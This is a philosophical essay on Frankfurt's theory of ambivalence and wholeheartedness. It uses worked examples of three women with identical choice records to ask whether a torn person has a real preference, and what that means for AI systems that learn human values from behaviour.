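# Ambivalence and Real Preference: Whether There Is Always Something a Person Wants, and What This Means for Learning Values from Behaviour

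## What would a person's real preference be?

In philosophy, ambivalence is a conflict within a person's will, a use of the word that comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The person has two wishes that she cannot satisfy together, accepts both as her own, and has not taken a side between them. The everyday use is broader, since someone who says she is ambivalent about dinner may only mean that she doesn't care. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* quotes Frankfurt's claim that for an ambivalent person there is "no univocal answer" to the question of what she really wants. Frankfurt calls the opposite condition wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person's will is not divided in this way, though she may still feel desires that she has rejected.

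Much work in economics and artificial intelligence is based on the assumption that people have preferences and that an observer can work out what they are. If Frankfurt is right, some people have no preference about some choices, so there is nothing for an observer to work out. But he may be wrong, and a torn person may have a preference they have not found yet.

### Desires, preferences and the evidence for them

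A desire is for one thing, such as a swim. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, remarked that saying someone wants to do something conveys little. The statement can be true even if the person feels nothing at the prospect, does not know she has the desire, would rather die than act on it, or does not "really" want to do it at all. It also does not indicate how strong the desire is, since a person can want a swim but want much more to stay dry.

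A preference compares two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a person's own evaluation of one item relative to another, and uses the standard notation: $X \succ Y$ means that she prefers X to Y, and $X \sim Y$ means that she is indifferent, ranking the two as exactly equal. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options,

$$X \succ Y \quad \text{or} \quad X \sim Y \quad \text{or} \quad Y \succ X.$$

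Most theories of choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. If none of these holds for some pair, the person's preferences are incomplete. Everyday choices require less, as the entry points out. Someone choosing one of five objects who knows which she likes most doesn't need to rank the other four.

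Evidence about a person's preferences comes from what she does and what she says. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for her if she ever picks X when she could have had Y. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to go further and define preference in terms of choice, without mentioning mental states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed him. A stated preference is what she answers when asked. One can treat her answer as more behaviour or as a report from the only person with direct access to her mind, and it carries more authority if treated as a report. Stated and revealed preferences often conflict. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) connects this conflict with what psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap, and notes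 that a person's actions may not match her values because her circumstances constrain her or because she is trading one value off against another.

Value learning is the attempt to use evidence of this sort to build an AI system that acts on what people want. Its designers collect choices, statements or comparisons, fit a numerical score (a reward function) that would explain them, and train the system to produce whatever scores highest. In inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence is a person's observed actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, uses people's comparisons of the system's answers, in which they mark the better ones. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on fitting AI to human values and found that most of them never define values and use preferences in their place. They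 gathered the papers by following citations from four well-known ones, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample leaned towards preferences from the start. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes working from behaviour as attractive because the system has access to it and welfare economists have studied the method well. It also objects that choices give information only about situations people actually meet, and that satisfying revealed preferences may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy.

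### Three people with the same record

Suppose three women each have one free evening a week. Each can spend it with her family (option A) or on her own work (option B), and over a year each chooses A on 26 evenings and B on the other 26.

Ida is indifferent. Either evening suits her equally well, and when the day comes she does whichever is handier.

Tess has sided with A. She decided some time ago to spend the free evening with her family, and she wants to act on that decision. But she is also drawn to the work, and in half the weeks she gives in and is annoyed with herself afterwards. Her conflict is a case of temptation. On Frankfurt's distinction, as Swindell (2010) explains it in *Ambivalence*, a tempted person has already decided which desire should move her, so she is struggling against a desire she rejects.

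Amira is ambivalent. She wants to be with her family and she wants to get on with her work, and both wishes feel like her own. She minds about the unfinished pages on family evenings and about the dinner she is missing when she is at her desk. When she chooses, she does not feel, as Tess does, that she has kept or broken a resolution, because she has made none. Swindell describes a man in nearly the same position, who wants to raise children well and to devote himself intensely to his career. He accepts both desires as his and cannot settle which of them he wants to act on.

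Suppose we apply the simple revealed-preference rule to the year's record and count every week as the same choice. Each woman has picked A when she could have had B, so A is at least as good as B for her. She has also picked B when she could have had A, so B is at least as good as A. By the standard definition, the two options are then equal, and the rule classes all three women as indifferent. This is right about Ida and plainly wrong about Tess. If Frankfurt is right, it is also wrong about Amira, because he holds that an ambivalent person neither prefers one of the alternatives nor likes them equally.

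### Four senses of "really wants"

Part of the trouble is that "what she really wants" can mean several things, and people slide between them without noticing.

A person's "real preference" can mean the desire they act on. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for this effective desire, which moves a person all the way to action. Even a settled intention does not count, because a person can intend one thing and do another when a competing desire is stronger. This sense is the closest to revealed preference, and it is what people mean when they say "look at what she does, that's what she really wants."

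Often, though, people use "real preference" to mean the desire a person endorses, the one she wants to be moved by. Feldman and Hazlett describe a reluctant smoker who wants a cigarette but "really" wants not to smoke. If she smokes anyway, her effective desire is for the cigarette, but nobody who knew her well would offer her one on the ground that she really wants to smoke.

A person can also judge which option is best, all things considered. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that the word "preference" covers such judgements as well as dispositions to choose and subjective likings, which are quite different things. Liking settles little in Amira's case, because she likes both kinds of evening. A person usually endorses the desire for the option she judges best, but she may not. For example, a woman may conclude that taking over the family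 firm is best for her in every respect she can think of, and still not want that conclusion to move her.

A person's real preference might also be what she would want after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. These preferences are hypothetical, and the entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to infer them from a person's current preferences and circumstances.

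In easy cases, the differences between these senses do not matter. Someone might order the same vegetarian curry every Friday, be glad to be the sort of person who does, think it the best thing on the menu, and still think so after a month's consideration. She really wants the curry in every sense. Ida's case is nearly as easy, except that the answer is a tie. For Tess and Amira, the answer depends on which sense is meant.

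| | Ida | Tess | Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desire that wins in action | A in half the weeks, B in the others | A in half the weeks, B in the others | A in half the weeks, B in the others |
| The desire she endorses | Either, and she does not mind which | A | Both, in conflict |
| The option she judges best | The two are equal | A | Perhaps neither |
| What she would want after reflection | Probably still a tie | Probably A | Open |

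Tess's behaviour points both ways, but everything else about her points to A. The natural reading is that she really wants the family evening and often fails to act accordingly. A sceptic could reply that twenty-six evenings at her desk might show that she cares about the work more than she admits, and that she sides with the family because she thinks a good mother should. If so, long reflection might lead her to drop both the resolution and the guilt. This reading is not absurd, and nothing in the diary rules it out. But although the sceptic and the ordinary observer disagree about which option Tess really prefers, both assume that she really prefers one.

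For Amira, switching from one sense to another does not help in the same way. Her actions alternate, and she endorses both wishes but cannot act on both in one evening. She may have no verdict about which option is best. Even if she had one, she could grant that A is better on balance and still endorse both wishes, since ambivalence divides, in a phrase of Frankfurt's that Feldman and Hazlett quote, "neither a person's reason nor his affects, but his will". Reflection might bring her to A or to B, or leave her ambivalent, and the result might depend on whether she began by thinking about her children or about her book.

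### Unknown or absent

An observer who cannot say what Amira prefers may be facing either of two situations.

One problem is unidentifiability, where there may be a fact about what a person prefers but the available data cannot determine it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the case of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases fit the obvious explanation that she likes apples more, but they fit just as well with the absurd hypothesis that she values only buying exactly ten apples followed by exactly two oranges. They are also consistent with her shopping for a neighbour. She may know perfectly well which fruit she likes better, and a short conversation might settle it.

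The other is indeterminacy, where there is no fact for evidence to establish. If a man's hair is thinning, his barber could count every hair and measure every bare patch, and people who knew the results might still disagree over whether he is bald. On the usual view of such borderline cases, the word "bald" has no exact cutoff, so their disagreement does not come from ignorance about his head.

A missing preference and an undetected one can look alike from outside. In either case, an observer who collects data and gets no answer has learned only that the data do not settle the question. For example, the diaries of Ida and Tess are identical, but they leave out that Ida ranks the evenings equally and that Tess has taken a side. So failing to find a preference in Amira's record is no evidence that she lacks one.

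Frankfurt writes in one place that the ambivalent person does not know what he really wants, which sounds like ignorance of a fact. Feldman and Hazlett call the phrase misleading for this reason, and take his considered view to be that ambivalence entails indeterminacy. Their main example shows how hard it is in practice to tell ignorance from indeterminacy. Sergio has been going out with David for a few months. They have great chemistry and like the same stupid television shows, but David groans whenever Sergio starts to analyse one of them, and Sergio half wants to carry on and half wants to break it off. He might love David on some days and not on others, or in one respect and not in another, or steadily but without much passion. There might also be no fact of the matter about whether he loves him. The story is compatible with all of these, and Sergio himself might be unable to choose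 among them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some gaps can close in only one way, because the person already has a complete ranking and can discover it by thinking or introspecting. If Amira is like this, she has a preference that is still unknown. Other gaps can close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Amira might then come to prefer A, but she would be forming that preference rather than discovering it. Still other gaps may never close, as with a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. In the last two cases, Amira has no preference between the evenings for now.

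A system that learns from Amira's choices also faces the question of whether her preference between A and B is unknown or absent. If it is unknown, better evidence could in principle reveal it, so the system's designers have a reason to keep looking. If she has no preference, no amount of evidence about her present state will reveal one, and any ranking of A and B the system produces will have come from somewhere other than Amira.

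## How does Frankfurt explain ambivalence?

For Frankfurt, Amira has no preference between the two evenings. He bases this on his account of how a person comes to have a settled will, which he began in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) and revised in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), *The Faintest Passion* (1992) and his Tanner Lectures of 2004. On this account, a person who has a desire must also decide what attitude to take towards it, and an ambivalent person does not finish deciding.

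### From a desire to a will

Suppose that on a free evening Amira notices that she wants to have dinner with her family, to work on her book, and to read the messages on her teenage daughter's phone. These are first-order desires, since each is a desire to do something. She did not choose them. Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, calls whatever a person finds in herself at this point "psychic raw material".

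Amira then reflects on her desires. Frankfurt thinks people can do this because they can step back from their thoughts and feelings and observe them. He thinks small children and other animals just follow their strongest impulse. Amira can also want to have a desire or want to be rid of it. These are second-order desires, and she can form them without careful thought or even full awareness.

On reflection, a person accepts or rejects each of her desires. Frankfurt calls acceptance "identification". She may accept a desire gladly or "in weary resignation", and it need not make her proud. She only has to give its satisfaction some place, perhaps a very low one, among her preferences and priorities. People do this so easily that they rarely notice it, and Frankfurt calls it the default condition. He thinks a person makes a desire her own by accepting it now, even if her upbringing or luck produced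 it. Here he disagrees with Aristotle, who held that we are responsible for our characters because we helped to cause them.

A person who rejects a desire gives it no place among the things they weigh in deciding what to do. Amira is appalled that she wants to read her daughter's messages, and she does not weigh the wish against her daughter's privacy. Frankfurt's example is a father who loves his son and is suddenly gripped by a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but the father does not really want to kill his son. Some philosophers hold that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it, so the father would have a weak reason to kill his son, outweighed by much stronger reasons not to. Frankfurt finds this preposterous. He thinks a desire gives a person only the problem of whether to accept it, and since the father rejects this one, he has no reason at all to kill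 his son.

Amira has now accepted two desires and cannot satisfy both this evening, so she still has to settle which one is to move her. Wanting a particular desire to move her is a second-order volition, which goes further than accepting that desire as one influence among several. Settling this usually takes no effort, as when someone who would like both to read and to go for a walk decides on the walk. The desire that does move Amira becomes her will, and her will is free if that is the desire she wanted to move her. Frankfurt compares a rejected desire that moves her anyway to a tyrant, because it has power over her without authority.

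Most inner conflict along this route is not ambivalence. Someone who can't choose between a steak and a vegetarian meal has conflicting first-order desires, but, as Swindell points out, she is ambivalent only if she also has a second-order conflict. She might, for example, be unable to decide whether her desire for pleasure or her desire for health should move her. Amira's conflict is of this sort. She has dealt with the wish to read the messages and accepted the other two desires, but she has no second-order volition in favour of either. Swindell quotes Frankfurt's 1971 statement that a person with an unresolved conflict of this kind has "no preference concerning which of his first-order desires is to be his will".

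When a person doesn't much mind losing one of two conflicting wishes, that wish often fades and the conflict passes. Frankfurt gives the example of an idle inclination to flick away a crumb, which we may be quite willing to act on and equally willing to lose. Caring about something is different because it includes wanting to go on wanting it. If Amira noticed that she was losing interest in her book, she would regard this as a lapse and try to revive the interest, and the same is true of her evenings with her children. She is therefore committed to keeping both of the wishes that conflict.

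### The unwilling addict and the ambivalent one

Frankfurt's best-known example from 1971 is a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, so his first-order desires conflict, but he is sure which one he wants to win. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, such an addict acts on his own desire whether or not he takes the drug, yet his will is not the one he wants. Frankfurt contrasts him with another addict, whom he calls a wanton, who has no second-order volitions. The wanton may have the same two desires, but he does not care which of them moves him.

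An ambivalent addict would differ from both the unwilling addict and the wanton. A singer might believe that the drug helped her write her best songs and that it is wrecking her marriage. She accepts both her desire to keep taking it and her desire to stop, and can't settle which should move her. If she takes the drug, she can't say, as the unwilling addict could, that something alien to her defeated her. She isn't a wanton either, because she cares very much which desire prevails.

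| | Feels both pulls | Cares which desire moves her | Has taken a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the drug |
| Wanton addict | Perhaps | No | No |
| Ambivalent addict | Yes | Yes | No |

In 1971 Frankfurt was more alarmed by how the ambivalent person resembles the wanton than by how they differ. Neither has a second-order volition, and he thought such volitions are what make a human being a person. So he concluded that a severe enough conflict among someone's second-order desires "destroys him as a person" and leaves him a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move him. Levine quotes these words in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* and adds an example, since Frankfurt gives none. A man wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical, so every political post he reads pulls him both ways.

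Frankfurt restricts this verdict to people whose conflict is so severe that they cannot identify decisively with any of their conflicting desires. It seems much too harsh for this man, or for Amira, who is still a person on her free evenings. Frankfurt is milder in his 2004 lectures, where he lists ambivalence among the troubles that come with the human ability to observe oneself, and says that except in extreme forms such troubles are "too commonplace to be regarded as pathological".

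### Why should the higher desire speak for the person?

The unwilling addict's wish to stay off the drug is only another desire. It is about his other desires, but this alone does not explain why it, rather than the craving, should count as what he really wants. If it counts because he has a third-order desire to be guided by it, then that desire needs backing from a fourth-order desire, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the regress objection.

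This objection threatens Frankfurt's account of ambivalence as well as his account of free will. If a second-order desire is no more truly a person's own than a craving, his distinction between temptation and ambivalence fails, and Amira's conflict is like any other conflict between desires.

Frankfurt had seen the difficulty in 1971. He allowed that people can have desires of the third order and higher, but claimed that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the levels above, so no further questions about those levels remain. The philosopher Gary Watson was not persuaded. In a 1975 passage that opens the discussion in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he asks what gives these higher volitions any special relation to oneself. He says a "decisive commitment" is arbitrary if it just means that going to a higher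 level is not allowed.

According to Peeters, Frankfurt conceded in 1987 that his earlier account had been obscure, and tried to explain what is decisive about such a commitment. He compared it to checking a sum. A woman adds up a column of figures, gets 418, and adds it up again. She could go on checking forever, since any check might contain a mistake, but at some point she stops and accepts 418. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she has decided that more checking is not warranted, but she need not have concluded that every further check would agree. She has a reason to stop, so stopping is not arbitrary, and she does not need to have completed an endless series of checks. Frankfurt thinks a person can make up her mind about a desire in the same way. Feldman and Hazlett quote him as saying that someone who does this is trying to make himself into "an integrated whole".

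On this version, an ambivalent person is someone who has not made the decision. But a decision does not always end the ambivalence. A man might decide on Monday to forgive his brother and find on Tuesday that he is as angry as before and half endorses the anger. His decision is now another attitude that he may or may not endorse, so Watson's question applies to it as well.

In *The Faintest Passion* Frankfurt therefore turned from decision to satisfaction. A wholehearted person is satisfied with the condition of her will, which Frankfurt describes as "an absence of restlessness or resistance". This satisfaction involves no enthusiasm or self-congratulation. It is supposed to end the regress because an absence is not a further desire and so needs no higher desire to endorse it. In 2004 Frankfurt connected the idea with Spinoza's *acquiescentia in se ipso*, which he reads literally as acquiescence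 to being the person one is. Someone can acquiesce in this way and still suffer terribly or fail at what she attempts.

Peeters grants that decision and satisfaction both stop the regress, but argues that neither provides sufficient grounds for being a person. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects that satisfaction makes identification depend on the person's own attitudes towards her desires, and he proposes an objective test instead.

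Satisfaction also can't be the whole difference between a wholehearted person and an ambivalent one. After some years of being torn, Amira might stop minding it and stop trying to change it. She would then feel no restlessness about the state of her will, but she still would not have taken a side. In the same essay, Frankfurt also requires a wholehearted person to be "resolutely on the side of one of the forces struggling within him". Satisfaction may explain why someone who has taken a side needs nothing further to back it up, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to take a side.

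These revisions also changed Frankfurt's subject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that the early cases are about how an addict's first-order desires relate to his higher-order volitions, while later articles ask a similar question about how the higher-order elements relate to each other. Ambivalence is a conflict among those higher-order elements, and it became central to what Frankfurt meant by a free will. In 1971 he wrote that a person whose desires agree only by "happy chance" may feel that he lacks free will (quoted on a Pomona College course page). By 2004 he thought blind chance could produce a free will, because all that matters is how the person's desires fit together when she acts. If so, a conflict among Amira's higher-order desires is enough to make her will unfree, whatever caused it.

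### Neither one, nor the other, nor both equally

In the 1987 essay, Frankfurt says there is "no univocal answer" to what an ambivalent person really wants. In the passage that Feldman and Hazlett quote, he gives two ways this can happen. The person may be drawn both towards and away from the same thing, or his preferences about what he wants may not be "fully integrated". Both explanations refer to the state of his will, and neither mentions a lack of information.

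*The Faintest Passion* contains a more exact version. The person feels inclined in one direction and in the contrary direction, and his attitude towards these inclinations is "unsettled". It follows, Frankfurt says, that he does not prefer one alternative, does not prefer the other, and does not like them equally. In the notation for preferences, with A as the family evening and B as the evening's work, none of the following is true of Amira:

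$$A \succ B, \qquad B \succ A, \qquad A \sim B.$$

This is an incomplete preference in the standard sense, although Frankfurt reaches it through a theory of the will rather than the formal theory of choice.

Amira leans neither way, but this does not mean she likes her options equally, because liking two things equally is itself a settled attitude. Ida has that attitude: she has compared her evenings, found neither better, and is content to leave it there. Amira has not reached any conclusion from her comparison, not even that her options are equal.

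Frankfurt concludes that a person whose attitude is unsettled has no real preference. This follows if really preferring A means taking A's side, since she has not taken a side. But a preference might exist before she takes a side, perhaps in how deeply she cares about one of the options. Her unsettled attitude would then show only that she has not yet recognised her preference. Frankfurt's conclusion is therefore only as well supported as his view that a person's own stance decides what she really wants.

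His wording sometimes suggests the opposite. The remark that an ambivalent person "does not know what he really wants", which Feldman and Hazlett call misleading, also comes from *The Faintest Passion*. Frankfurt makes a similar remark in the same essay, as Swindell quotes it, when he says that a wholehearted person must know where he stands and "must know what he wants".

The surrounding argument still favours reading him as denying that there is a fact about what an ambivalent person really wants. Frankfurt writes that the division in such a person's will keeps him from settling on any coherent alternative, and that this means he does not know what he wants. The ignorance therefore results from the division. If ignorance were the underlying trouble, the cure would be to find something out, but Frankfurt's cure is to take a side. People can also fail to know something because there is nothing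 yet to know, as when nobody at half-time knows which team has won. So it can be literally true that Amira does not know which evening she really wants, even if no fact about it exists.

In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt insists that what a person cares about is a "straightforwardly factual" question. It is often outside her control, since nobody can start or stop loving something merely by deciding to, and she can be wrong about what she has reason to care about. So a woman could believe she is torn when she cares about one option far more than she has noticed. She has a preference she hasn't detected, and on Frankfurt's account she is not ambivalent. But facts about what people care about do not always determine a preference. It may be a fact that Amira cares about both her family and her book, without there being any fact about which she wants to win this evening.

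### Accepting a desire and ordering the accepted ones

Swindell thinks Frankfurt's account is seriously ambiguous between identifying with a desire and willing it. In some passages the ambivalent person is "indecisive concerning whether to be for or against a certain psychic position", which suggests that she cannot tell whether to accept a given desire as her own. In others she has accepted both desires but cannot put them in order, and Frankfurt advises her to "give up trying to have things both ways" and find a coherent order. Swindell finds the same ambiguity in Frankfurt's writing on free will. Sometimes it seems enough to act on any desire one accepts, and sometimes one has to act on the particular desire one wanted to be effective.

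Her criticism is less convincing where she suggests that, in the passages about ordering, the ambivalent person likes or dislikes both alternatives equally. That would contradict Frankfurt's denial that the person likes them equally. But someone can be unable to order two desires without ranking them as equal, and Frankfurt says the ambivalent person is in this position.

The rest of Swindell's criticism is useful because it turns the ambiguity into a distinction between two places where ambivalence can arise. The first is in accepting or rejecting a desire. Suppose a woman's brother cheated her out of an inheritance, and she wants to see him humiliated. On some days she thinks this is a fair thing to want and stands behind it. On others the wish disgusts her. She hasn't settled whether revenge is one of her goals, so she isn't weighing it against another goal.

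Swindell's main example of difficulty in ordering is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. He must kill his daughter Iphigenia or fail his army, and he says that either choice brings sorrow. He is sure that he wants to save his daughter and also his men. Both desires are his own, but he cannot settle which of them should move him. Amira is in the same position, with much less at stake.

The distinction affects what would help. The woman with the brother needs to make up her mind about one desire, which might require thinking about what kind of sister she wants to be. Thinking more about his love for Iphigenia would not help Agamemnon, because he has never doubted it.

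In a footnote Swindell adds that a person's ambivalence can be confined to a small part of what he wants. She imagines someone who accepts four desires for the afternoon, including going to the beach, to the park and to a bookstore. He has already settled that it will be the beach or the park, and is ambivalent only between those two. Likewise, Amira may be quite sure that she would rather spend her free evening with her family or on her book than clearing out the garage. If C is the garage, then

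$$A \succ C \quad \text{and} \quad B \succ C,$$

and only the comparison between A and B is missing. Frankfurt's claim that there is no answer to what an ambivalent person really wants should be read with this limit. It concerns the options she is divided over, and leaves everything else she prefers as it was.

David Svolba published a reply to Swindell in 2011, and Frankfurt's own lectures also partly answer her. In 2004 Frankfurt defined identifying with a desire as giving its satisfaction "some position—however inferior" in the order of one's preferences. Accepting a desire is then already a step towards ordering it, so the two are less separate than Swindell's analysis makes them. Her cases still differ, though, because the position need not be exact. Amira can place both of her wishes well above the garage without placing either above the other.

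One published reservation about Swindell's terms, too, is that Frankfurt treats identification as itself a form of willing, so "identifying" and "willing" are poor names for two separate things. The same critic suspects that the distinction confuses two ideas of autonomy, controlling oneself and expressing who one really is. The complaint about names is fair, because Swindell uses "forms a will" to mean settling which desire one wants to be effective, whereas for Frankfurt a person's will is the desire that actually is effective. But the woman with the brother and Agamemnon have different problems, even if Swindell's terms for them are poor.

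### Still torn after deciding

Swindell also distinguishes two degrees of ambivalence. In paralysing ambivalence, the person does not settle which desire she wants to act on. Agamemnon is in this state before he chooses, and so is Swindell's Mr. X, a hospital patient who must decide whether to stay on a ventilator. In residual ambivalence, the person does settle this, but she still feels the pull of the other desire, which she also accepts.

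Her example of the residual kind is John, who is engaged to Chris and has a young daughter with Chris. He grew up Catholic and let his religion lapse in his teens. In recent months he has gone back to the Church and begun to feel called to the priesthood. He accepts as his own both this desire and his desire for a life with Chris and their daughter. After some time and much turmoil, he commits himself to his family. When he feels like looking at a web page for priests, he turns his mind to something else. When he misses the Church, he reminds himself of what he would lose by going back, and he and Chris start therapy to improve their relationship. But the pull returns when he drives past a church or sees a book on Catholicism in a shop.

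John still feels torn, but he has a real preference. He wants his desire for a life with Chris to be the one that guides him, and he is taking steps to make sure it does. The three denials in *The Faintest Passion* fit Agamemnon before his choice, but they do not fit John. So a person can be torn between two desires, accept both of them, and still have a real preference.

Frankfurt probably would not call John ambivalent. Feldman and Hazlett say that, for Frankfurt, a person is ambivalent when she identifies with an inconsistent set of desires. John fits this definition because he accepts two desires that he cannot satisfy together. But Frankfurt also says that an ambivalent person has not taken a side, and John has. This second test seems closer to what Frankfurt needs. Almost everyone accepts desires that conflict, and someone who would enjoy both the sea and the mountains, and has happily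 booked the sea, is not divided in her will. If taking a side is the test, Swindell's "residual ambivalence" is a broader use of the word than Frankfurt's, and Frankfurt's claim about missing preferences was never meant to cover it.

Her wider use also changes the boundary between ambivalence and temptation. Frankfurt confines temptation to rejected desires, but Swindell thinks that a desire the person accepts can tempt her too. She imagines accepting her fondness for ice cream at dinner, deciding to eat something healthy tonight, and wanting the ice cream anyway. She recognises that this makes every case of residual ambivalence a case of temptation. If John left his family to become a priest, he would be weak-willed, even though he had never disowned the desire he acted on. He resembles Tess, who has also settled on her family and feels a pull the other way, except that Tess rejects the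 pull.

A person's feelings do not reliably distinguish these conditions. Swindell holds that ambivalence is a structure of the will, which the feeling of being torn typically accompanies but need not. She also points out that temptation and regret can feel much the same. A person who feels regret may regret how she ordered her desires or only that she had to order them at all. John's regret, if he has any, is likely to be that he could not have both lives. Agamemnon eventually chooses his army, and Swindell suggests that he may regret the wrong he did to Iphigenia without regretting the choice. His grief therefore does not show that he secretly preferred to save her.

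A person's decision about which desire should move her may also hold only for a time. Swindell defines forming a will as settling which desire is to be effective at a particular time. On a given Friday, Amira might decide that her love of the work should guide her that evening, without deciding anything about later Fridays. She would then have a settled will for one evening, and perhaps a different one the next week, but she would still not have decided which of the two desires she wants to put first in her life. Or she might not decide even for the evening, and just act on whichever desire is stronger when it arrives. She would then act every week without a second-order volition, and her diary would look the same as if she had decided each time.

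## Is there a hidden fact about what the ambivalent person wants?

Frankfurt's claim that Amira has no preference rests on his view that a person's own stance settles what she really wants. Someone who rejects this view can hold that one of the two evenings matters more to Amira even though she has never taken a side, but must then explain what makes this true. One explanation is that she might have a preference she hasn't noticed. Another is that her real wants might be her judgements about what is worth doing, and a third is that they might be her deepest desires, whatever she thinks of them. On each of these accounts, some people who feel torn do have a real preference, but it is less clear that Amira has one on any of them.

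### A preference she has not noticed

People sometimes discover what they want. A man spends weeks unable to choose between two job offers, then one firm withdraws its offer and he is surprised by how relieved he feels. We would naturally say he preferred the other job all along. Amira may also have a preference she hasn't discovered yet.

If a person has a preference she hasn't noticed, some fact about her must make it her preference. The philosopher Chandra Sripada has a detailed proposal about what that fact could be, which Rudy-Hiller describes and criticises in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. Sripada thinks a person's real self consists of her cares, and he defines a care by its effects. Someone who cares about a thing desires it for its own sake and is committed to keeping that desire going if it fades. She also tends to judge the thing good, and her feelings depend on how it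 fares. She need not endorse the care or know that she has it, and she can think she cares about something when she doesn't. In Rudy-Hiller's example, someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood suddenly realises that its rules mean nothing to her.

Suppose a friend of Amira's looks for these effects. If Amira cheered up whenever a family evening fell through, and was miserable whenever she lost an evening's work, the friend would have good reason to think she cared more about the book. But Amira is committed to both interests and has regrets on both kinds of evening, so losing one of the options would not bring her the job-seeker's simple relief. (His relief is weaker evidence than it looks, too, because people often warm to whatever they are left with.)

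The friend may not be able to work out which care is stronger overall, because the effects that define a care can point in different directions. Amira might be sadder about missed dinners but more determined to keep up the writing, and Sripada's definition, as Rudy-Hiller reports it, gives no rule for weighing sadness against determination. Sripada accepts that cares can conflict, and on what he calls a "mosaic conception", the contents of a person's self can be inconsistent with each other. So Amira could know everything about her cares without finding in them a ranking of the two evenings.

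Introspection is not much help in telling whether a person has a ranking. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, takes up the philosopher Patricia Marino's idea that ordinary and intractable conflicts feel the same to the person who has them. Outside observers, meanwhile, can find hidden cares too easily. As Rudy-Hiller points out, we can almost always redescribe an action so that it seems to come from something the person cares about. Even an addict who hates his addiction could be described as taking the drug because he cares about pleasure. Similarly, an observer who was sure that Amira preferred her family could explain away every evening at her desk, and one who was sure of the opposite could explain away the dinners.

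### What she judges worth doing

Gary Watson, who asked why a higher-order desire should have any special relation to oneself, argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that the phrase "what one most wants" is ambiguous. It can mean the object of a person's strongest desire or the thing she values most. These can differ because people sometimes desire things they do not value at all. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly might want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing so. More often, a person values what she desires but desires it more strongly than its value to her would justify.

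Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Combined with her factual beliefs, they produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. He calls these values her valuational system. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. When the two diverge, her own desires may keep her from getting what she really wants. Watson's account doesn't need a hierarchy of desires. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and then want a particular desire to prevail because of their answer.

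On this account, some people who feel torn do have a real preference. Watson describes a woman whose upbringing has left her averse to divorce, and who still feels that way though she sees no justification for staying in her marriage. On his view, she really wants to leave. If Amira's wish to be with her family were only guilt of this kind, and on calm reflection she saw nothing in favour of those evenings, her real preference would be for the book.

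But Amira values both evenings. Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. The other thinks there is something to be said for sex but more to be said for celibacy, so he loses something he values. Amira resembles the second man because she loses something she values whichever evening she chooses. Unlike him, though, she has no answer when she asks herself what to do, all things considered.

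Watson allows for this. He argues that a person must judge from some standpoint, since she can only disown some of her values by relying on others. But he adds that she may have more than one standpoint, and that a standpoint need not be "completely determinate". There may be conflicts she cannot resolve and matters on which she does not know what to say. He is inclined to think that when the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. This is close to Frankfurt's early worry that extreme conflict destroys someone as a person. Watson looks for what a person wants in her values rather than her desires, but values can conflict too.

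The appeal to a cool moment raises another difficulty. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily colour a person's evaluations, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. In his example, she can tell that the desire distorted her judgement because her judgement before the desire matches her judgement after it. Amira may have no such baseline. Suppose she puts her family first on the morning after a good dinner and her book first on the morning after a good night's work. Both judgements are calm and sincere, and she has no third judgement to show which is distorted.

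### Her deepest desires

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is wronging Jim's owner. If we go by Huck's considered judgement, he should want to turn Jim in. Most readers think better of Huck and suppose he acts on what he really cares about.

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, use "inverse akrasia" for cases like this, where someone does the right thing against his own moral convictions. They argue that such cases count against theories that identify a person with her reflective reason or her higher-order volitions. They propose instead that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the person's whole personality. They count a desire as well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep states.

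Their theory is about praise and blame, and they reject the idea of a real self. But it suggests that we could define a person's real preference as whatever her better-integrated desires favour, regardless of what she endorses. This definition gives the right result for Huck but is much less helpful for Amira. Her two wishes are both deep and conflict with each other, so the conflict we hoped to resolve makes both of them less well integrated.

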